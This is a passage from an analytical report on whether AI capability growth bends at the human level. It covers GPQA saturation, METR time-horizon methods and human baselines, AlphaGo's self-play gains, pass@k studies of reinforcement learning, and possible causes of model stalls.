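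The best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 39% in November 2023 to 87.7% in December 2024 and 96.0% in September 2026. Models passed the specialists in the first of these two periods, and progress then slowed from about 45 points a year to under 5. In log-odds it slowed from 2.2 a year to 0.7, which still looks like a bend. But if the seven disputed official answers are wrong, 96.0% is within about one question of the highest possible score. Dividing each score by that maximum before converting to log-odds gives 2.5 a year in the first period and 1.7 in the second. If just one of the seven is right, the second figure drops to 1.3.

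Correcting for lucky guesses would raise the estimated speed of progress in the first period, so some slowdown probably remains. That period also includes the arrival of models that reason at length, which may have made progress unusually fast. The exam is too close to saturation to show whether progress slows near the human level.

### Measuring ability in working hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, got round the 100% limit by expressing a model's ability as a length of human work. Their method at METR has four steps:

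1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. A curve relates the model's success rate to task length. The length at which it crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.
4. A straight line through the logarithms of the horizons, plotted against release dates, gives the doubling time.

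The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. With $t$ for the task's length and $h$ for the horizon, the curve is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model passes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can do, not how long the model runs, since models usually finish much faster than people.

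The first measurements ran from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons had doubled about every seven months. METR then enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and tested many of the models again. The table adds its figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which comes from a later note:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
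| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 to 3 h 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 | 1 h 57 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 | 2 h 50 to 12 h 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |

On this suite, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

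The rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, but this is weak evidence of a slowdown because the two figures come from different tasks. The older suite had no tasks over 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 12-hour figure, for Opus 4.6, also depends heavily on which tasks are included. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Starting from that figure, the doubling time would be under five months.

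*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, had put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and forecast a real slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so by METR's November estimate the slowdown had not started.

### The people who failed

A time horizon is based on how long tasks took the people who completed them, so it does not compare a model with the average person who tried them. In the original study, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR left out the failures when it calculated task length. If three engineers attempt a task and only one finishes, in four hours, METR records it as a four-hour task. A model that succeeds at such tasks half the time has a horizon of four hours, even though it succeeds more often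 than the engineers did.

Treated as a single model, METR's human baseliners would have had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours in the original data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was just below that level and o3 was above it, so models passed the baseliners around the spring of 2025. Model horizons have since risen to 27 hours, and they doubled faster after passing the baseliners than in the years before. If models plateaued at the level of these professionals, their horizons should have stalled at an hour or two.

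The baseliners are a modest standard, however. They averaged about five years' experience, and most had attended a leading university, but they lacked the background that people have in their own jobs. On a sample of problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, as Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR.

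*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included failed attempts as evidence that a task is longer. This raised horizons by 28% to 47% but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. That makes sense, because an error that lengthens every task by the same factor raises all horizons by that factor without changing their growth rate.

An error that increases with task length would distort the growth rate. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged suite, and used estimates for the others. Kwa credits Cunningham, by then a colleague at METR, with pointing out that a consistent mistake in those estimates could make the acceleration of 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. ErnestScribbler suggests, but could not test, that METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those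 tasks look too short compared with the rest.

### Where the two curves cross

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that METR should compare models directly with its human baseliners, because people also succeed less often on longer tasks. METR's human data imply a success rate of about 22% at 16 hours and, if the curve continues, about 3% at a month. On this view, a model doesn't need to succeed 50% of the time at every task length to count as human-level.

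The post therefore looks for the task length at which a model stops being more reliable than the baseliners. Write the log-odds of success as $a-b\ln t$, with the subscript $M$ for the model and $H$ for people. The two lines cross at

$$\ln t^{*}=\frac{a_M-a_H}{b_M-b_H}$$

Models do better than the human baseliners on short tasks, but their success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5 stayed ahead on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, although the post gives its 50% horizon as 2.3 hours. The task length up to which models beat the baseliners doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. A curve that accelerates to infinity fitted the data better than steady doubling, and implied that models would beat the baseliners at every task length by September 2026.

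Most of the dispute is about the human baseline. METR plays down the test subjects' success rates because they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The post concedes that this baseline is weak and tries stronger hypothetical ones. If motivated people would pass half of the 16-hour tasks, the projected date moves to December 2026, and if they would pass 80%, it moves to April 2027. Those pass rates are guesses, since nobody has paid a group of leading engineers enough to find out. Some engineers can certainly finish a two-day programming task reliably, but few of them are likely to take short contracts as test subjects.

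The formula is also unreliable when the two slopes are nearly equal, because its denominator approaches zero and the crossing point approaches infinity. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was about equal to the baseliners', and *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, from the discussion of the post, reports the result, which is over 800,000 years. One participant replied that the parameters or the whole approach must be wrong, and suspected that Claude's failures on fairly short tasks were responsible.

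METR's note on modelling supports that suspicion. When its researchers edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. So the post has a good case that models were already more reliable than these contractors at most of the lengths tested, but its 1.9-month doubling time is not a usable measure of the speed of progress.

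### Are the units equal?

Doubling a model's time horizon from two minutes to four may not be as big an improvement, or as small a one, as doubling it from two hours to four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost evenly outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

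This correction is evidence against a bend. GPT-4's horizon was in the flat stretch, so part of the rapid growth after 2023 reflected little real improvement. The growth since early 2025, when models reached and passed the baseliners, came in a range where each doubling was harder.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all such comparisons. Telling whether AI is accelerating or stalling requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does for temperature. He argues that no measure of AI ability has such a scale. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better.

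If he is right, nobody can prove that progress has kept the same pace past the human level. But a hard ceiling there would still be visible, because later models would stop outranking earlier ones whatever scale was used. Where models have kept improving well past the human baseline, ranking alone rules out such a ceiling.

A model passes a METR task by reaching a target score that represents human performance, and it gets no extra credit for a better solution. A model that exactly matched the best engineer on every task would pass them all, and its horizon could not be measured. Growth in horizons is therefore evidence against a plateau at the level of an ordinary professional, but it is compatible with one at the level of the best people.

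### Chess, Go and other fields

Game ratings continue above the level of the best human player. In chess, programs took 30 years to go from club player to champion level, from 1967, when MIT's Mac Hack entered human tournaments, to 1997, when Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov.

The rating of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, rose at about the same rate before and after it reached the level of a top human player. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing itself. On DeepMind's scale, the version that beat the European champion in October 2015 was rated 3,144. The version that beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, five months later was rated 3,739, a gain of about 119 points a month. The version that beat leading professionals online in January 2017 was rated 4,858, a further gain of about 112 points a month. These ratings are based largely on games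 between programs, which can exaggerate an advantage over people. AlphaGo also wasn't a language model, and it could score every game it played, so it is a precedent for tasks with checkable results but not for work that people have to judge.

Comparing fields offers another test, because models are closer to the human level in some than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Yet the fields showed similar exponential growth. If closeness to the human level slowed progress, horizons should have grown more slowly in software than in screen use. But models had only just passed the baseliners in software at the time, so the study can't rule out a difference that appeared later.

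The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab puts models and groups of people on a common scale, which shows no slowdown in model progress up to the level of the typical specialist. Models took a little over a year to go from average human to skilled generalist, and roughly as long again to reach domain expert. The stable limit that Zhang, Jin and colleagues found for pretrained models on GPQA is far below the specialists' scores, so it isn't a bend at the human level either.

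Progress on one broad index has even sped up. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic maintains its own version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that version with access to the company's internal data. Progress on it has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Drawing on other evidence as well, METR estimated that capabilities advanced about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

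The public models alone would also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the index and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Neither reading fits well with a general slowdown, although the index has no human baseline to show exactly where the change occurred relative to human performance.

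### Slower progress on messy work

All of these series depend on tasks with clear answers. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from such tests with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied.

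This is the best candidate for a slowdown, but it covers only four months at one company. Horizons at 80% are also very sensitive to faulty tasks, as Naam discusses. If one in five assignments can't be done as described, no model can have an 80% horizon of any length. The slow growth is also well below the level of the researchers who set the work, whereas a human-level ceiling should slow growth near that level.

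Kwa and colleagues had looked for such a split in their original data. They scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the less messy ones, with no plateau.

There is almost no data tracking models' progress over time on work that depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff raised their rating of the best models at designing evaluations from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Two verbal ratings can show improvement but not how fast it happened. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

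### What would count as a bend

Convincing evidence of a bend would require a human baseline from motivated experts on the same tasks, a scale with plenty of room above that baseline, and several models on each side of it, all tested on the same version of the suite. The bend would also have to last long enough to distinguish it from measurement error. Suppose time horizons double every four months until they reach the baseline and every eight months afterwards. A year after reaching it, they would have grown 2.8 times instead of 8 times. Because confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, that difference would be barely visible.

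Comparing when progress slows in different fields would help identify the cause. If reaching the human level caused the slowdown, progress in each field should slow when models matched that field's experts, so the slowdowns might be years apart. If progress in every field slowed within the same few months, a shortage of computing power or an exhausted training method would be a more likely explanation.

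No series meets these conditions and shows a bend at the human level. METR's horizons come closest to meeting them, and their growth sped up after models passed the baseliners. Scores on Mercor's accounting tasks kept rising past the average accountant's score until they reached 100%, and TasteVal's compute multiplier has kept rising above the level of its best experts, but both comparisons use only a handful of tasks. Forecasting could be a better test. The bots only drew level with Metaculus's professionals in summer 2026, and both sides get new questions each season, though chance also limits how far either can improve.

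## Why models stall where they do

Over several years, progress has not slowed at the human level, but models do stall on particular tasks. A lack of human data is only one possible reason. The table lists five, each with a prediction that could prove false.

| Explanation | What should end the stall | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The skill is missing from the training text | New examples of the skill | The same model succeeds once it has more time, a tool or a reward to train on |
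| There is no fast, reliable feedback to train on | An automatic score for the task, with no new text | Models stay stuck after long training against a sound score |
| The test can't register more | Corrected answers, or questions with more room at the top | Scores stay flat on the corrected test |
| The model lacks context, tools or memory | The files, tools and notes that a person doing the job would have | The model does no better with them |
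| The model had too little effort or a poor setup | More computing time, clearer instructions or better software around the model | The score stays the same whatever the setup |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same stall, but some are much easier to test than others. Giving a model more time or a search tool takes an afternoon. Testing whether missing text is the cause requires training one model with the text and another without it, as Li and colleagues did with elementary-school web pages. It therefore makes sense to check the easier explanations first. For example, faulty answer keys explain the apparent plateau on MMLU's virology questions.

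### Go with and without human games

Go provides the clearest test of whether rewards can take a system past the people it copied. David Silver, who later wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Sutton, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. In the version his team described in *Nature* in 2016, a network first learned to predict the moves of strong amateurs from about 30 million positions. Its prediction matched the player's actual move 57% of the time.

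A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winner's moves more probable. The copy eventually won more than 80% of its games against the original, a lead of about 240 rating points. The copy was trained on no additional human games, so the gain came from the rewards.

The full AlphaGo program still used the original imitation network to suggest moves to consider when it looked ahead. Those suggestions worked better than the ones from the stronger network trained on wins. Silver and his colleagues presumed that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while training on wins favours a single best one.

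AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, learned without any human games. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves and played better at first, but the self-taught program was playing better than it within 24 hours.

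In Go, human data limited the systems that imitated human play but not those that learned from rewards. But Go gives unusually good feedback, because somebody wins every game even if both sides play at random, so a complete beginner has something to learn from. A language model that wrote random text would almost never prove a theorem, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Developers therefore train models on human text first, and what a model can already do when it starts learning from rewards matters much more than it did in Go.

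### Counting success over many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

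$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. A pretrained model solves the easier one 20% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never:

| Attempts at each problem | Pretrained model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The model looks four times as good after training when it gets one attempt, but training also leaves it unable to solve, even in 256 attempts, a problem it could solve before.

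Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions further trained with reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest pretrained model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. The results for programming and for questions about images were similar.

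A model with hundreds of attempts might reach some right answers by luck. To check, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with sound reasoning in at least one solution, so lucky guesses explain little of the result.

Training on rewards makes the approaches that usually work more probable, and the others become too rare to appear. This looks like the loss of variety in AlphaGo. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that models could solve new problems after learning from a stronger model's worked solutions. Those solutions gave the models new examples, which fits the explanation that models stall where their training text lacks examples.

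But the experiment covers only the methods and amounts of training that were common in early 2025. For many of the models, reinforcement learning used only two public sets of mathematics problems. Yue and colleagues don't conclude that reinforcement learning can never add abilities, and they call for longer training, better exploration and tasks with many steps.

It is also hard to say what counts as a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a pretrained model gets each step right half the time. It completes the proof about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time. It has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now finish a proof it almost never finished before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026)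 argues that reinforcement learning works this way, by improving performance on solvable sub-tasks until the model can combine them into solutions it previously lacked.

### When every attempt fails

A problem that the model never solves teaches it nothing in the usual kind of reinforcement learning. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attempt more or less probable according to

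$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight fail, they all get 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, all eight fail 92% of the time.

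*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that successes are especially rare when a model has had no exposure to a subject or style of reasoning. Gaps in the training text can therefore leave a model with few correct answers to learn from, even if a program can score every answer.

Longer training is one way round the problem. In its 2025 ProRL experiment, NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed at every attempt, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. But the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so the experiment didn't test what rewards add to a model trained only on human text.

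Cai and colleagues combined rewards with a few worked solutions. They used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of competition mathematics problems. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model made 256 attempts at each training problem, which showed the researchers where its ability ran out.
2. A teacher model wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that the student could barely solve and ten just out of its reach. The student then learned from these solutions.
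3. Ordinary reinforcement learning followed, on problems of suitable difficulty.

After three rounds, the models' average pass@256 had risen by 9.8 percentage points. Reinforcement learning without the worked solutions lowered it by 0.5 points, consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding. Two of the three tests had only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises a score by over three points, but the average covers five models.

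Sixty solutions can't contain much mathematics that a pretrained model has never seen. More likely, they gave the model its first successes on hard problems, which reinforcement learning could then build on. If so, these models had stalled because they had no initial successes to learn from, not because of a large gap in the human record or the lack of an automatic score.

The training recipe also matters. Verma notes that DAPO, a refined form of this kind of reinforcement learning, beat a well-known result on competition mathematics with half the training steps, while the unrefined form scored far lower and collapsed. In one failure Verma describes, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The fault was in what the reward measured, but a developer who saw only the falling accuracy might have blamed the model or its data.

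All of these experiments used small models, so they can't settle how much reinforcement learning adds to frontier models. But o3 scored far above GPT-4o on tests even though their pretraining losses were roughly equal, so training after pretraining evidently improved performance a great deal, whether or not the improvement counts as a new ability.

### Where developers have added rewards

If feedback matters this much, models should have improved fastest where developers could train them on automatic scores. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress did not accelerate on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that kind of setup.

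This supports the feedback explanation only moderately. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change in the pace of progress. Developers also had other reasons to concentrate on programming, such as paying customers, and may have bought more programming data and built better programming tools at the same time.

Some work gives hardly any feedback to train on. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. If each choice takes a year to prove right or wrong, a model can't practise on thousands of them. People face the same difficulty, but they can learn from supervisors who have seen the results of many such choices and may never have written down what they learned. A gap in this kind of judgment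 could therefore come from missing feedback, missing text or both. TASTE measures only agreement with researchers, so its results can't show which is the cause.

### One company, very different success rates

Comparing tasks within one organisation removes some of the differences between studies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete researchers' assignments without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

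| Assignment | Period | Success without human help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | August to mid-October | 25% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | March | 23% |
| Research tasks of two to four hours | October | 46% |
| Research tasks of four to eight hours | March | 13% |
| Research tasks of four to eight hours | October | 35% |

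The gap between 79% and 25% doesn't fit well with the explanation that models stall where public text is missing. Plenty of software for serving models is public, while companies keep most records of their large training runs private. If a lack of public text were the limit, agents should find monitoring training runs harder than serving models.

The feedback explanation, in its simple form, doesn't easily account for the low figure either. A program can check whether code for serving models works and measure how fast it runs. But a realistic test may need many chips and real traffic, which would make the feedback slow and expensive. In that case, developers may have trained their models much less on this work than on ordinary programming.

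Lack of context seems a better explanation. Serving code has to work with a large private codebase and particular hardware, and some of the requirements may be unwritten. An agent that monitors a training run already has most of the information it needs. OpenAI could test this explanation by giving agents the design documents and past discussions that its engineers rely on. If the 25% barely changed, lack of context would be the wrong explanation.

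The two figures may also measure different things. If nothing goes wrong in 70% of monitoring assignments, an agent that always reports no problems would succeed 70% of the time. Without a human success rate for either task, nobody can tell whether a score of 25% is further below a skilled engineer's than a score of 79% is.

Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in the seven months after March. This is also evidence against a fixed limit set by human text, because people can't have doubled the written record of AI research in that time. However, OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the increase may not reflect ability alone. OpenAI may also have trained newer models on its own researchers' work, which would be new human data.

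### More time, better tools and added context

Explanations based on a lack of effort, tools or memory are the easiest to check, because researchers can vary these without changing the model. In an extreme example, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its first choice of move and 5,185 when it could look ahead before moving, a gain that came entirely from computation during the game. The first rating is below that of the program that beat the European champion, and the second is above that of every earlier version of AlphaGo.

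Language models can score much higher when software preserves their reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did on the ARC-AGI-3 games. The weaker GPT-5.6 also improved on these games, and needed fewer resources, when OpenAI turned on two settings. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, compaction, condenses a long history so that the model can continue working from it. The models had scored lower mostly because they lacked a record of their earlier work, but someone who saw only those scores could have concluded that they lacked a skill that people have.

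More effort can also help on tasks that depend on judgment, though on TASTE it consistently helped only Claude Fable 5. OpenAI reports that in scientists' early work with GPT-5, the model was sensitive to the software around it and to warm-up problems. A model that solves a hard problem only after working through an easier one already had most of the skill it needed.

People also perform better under better conditions. Doctors in Microsoft's study did better with textbooks and the internet, but few people would say these resources changed their ability as doctors.

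More attempts at a problem do not always make up for gaps in a model's training text. Li and colleagues left material out of their model's training text, and over a thousand attempts at each eighth-grade problem did not compensate for the omission.

### Which stalls look like missing expertise

Each explanation accounts for some of the known stalls, with varying certainty:

| Stall | What changed the result | Likeliest explanation |
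|---|---|---|
| MMLU virology at 55–60% | Removing faulty questions | The test |
| Early scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Keeping the model's reasoning, as well as newer models | Memory and setup, in part |
| Small models on hard mathematics | A few worked solutions, then rewards | Feedback that never got started |
| Choosing between research proposals | More effort, for one model | Feedback or unwritten expertise |
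| OpenAI's code for serving models | Not tested | Probably context |
| Eighth-grade problems after elementary-school text | Training on unfiltered text | Missing text |
| Questions about rare facts | More relevant documents, or looking them up | Missing text, with a cheap remedy |

The elementary-school model is the clearest case of missing expertise because its makers removed it. Rare facts can also be missing, but a model with a search tool can often find them. The harder cases involve skills that experts use every day but seldom write down.

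Work at a computer's command line seems to be one of these. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow into practical tasks that a program could check. They then recorded every command AI agents used on the tasks, along with its result. After training on 15,300 of these records, Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 24.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, which was about seven times its earlier score.

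Questions and answers like these were already on the web, and the model had very likely seen many of them. They usually leave out the work between question and answer, where someone looks at a file, changes something, and checks whether the change had the intended effect.

The best-performing model produced the least useful training records. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.4% on the test and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%. But when Qwen3-32B was trained on equal numbers of their records from the same tasks, it scored 15.5% with Claude's and 20.6% with DeepSeek's. Claude solved the tasks in about half as many turns and rarely looked at a file before changing it. To test whether looking first mattered, Yang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B from learning from some of those checks in DeepSeek's records, and its score fell from 20.6% to 17.2%. When they left out the same number of turns at random, it fell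 only to 19.1%.

The student model scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek, slightly more than after training on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones. The failed attempts contained no correct solutions, so the student must have learned something about how to approach the tasks.

In this case, models rather than people generated the records of the missing expertise by working on tasks that a program could check, though the student remained well below both teachers. This approach is much less practical for a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse, because the signs may never reach the medical record and no program can simulate thousands of realistic patients and check what the nurse noticed. OpenAI says GPT-5 sometimes missed subtleties specific to a scientific field, which could be expertise of this kind. To find out, researchers would have to give the model the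 relevant papers and more time, then see whether it still missed what a specialist would have caught.
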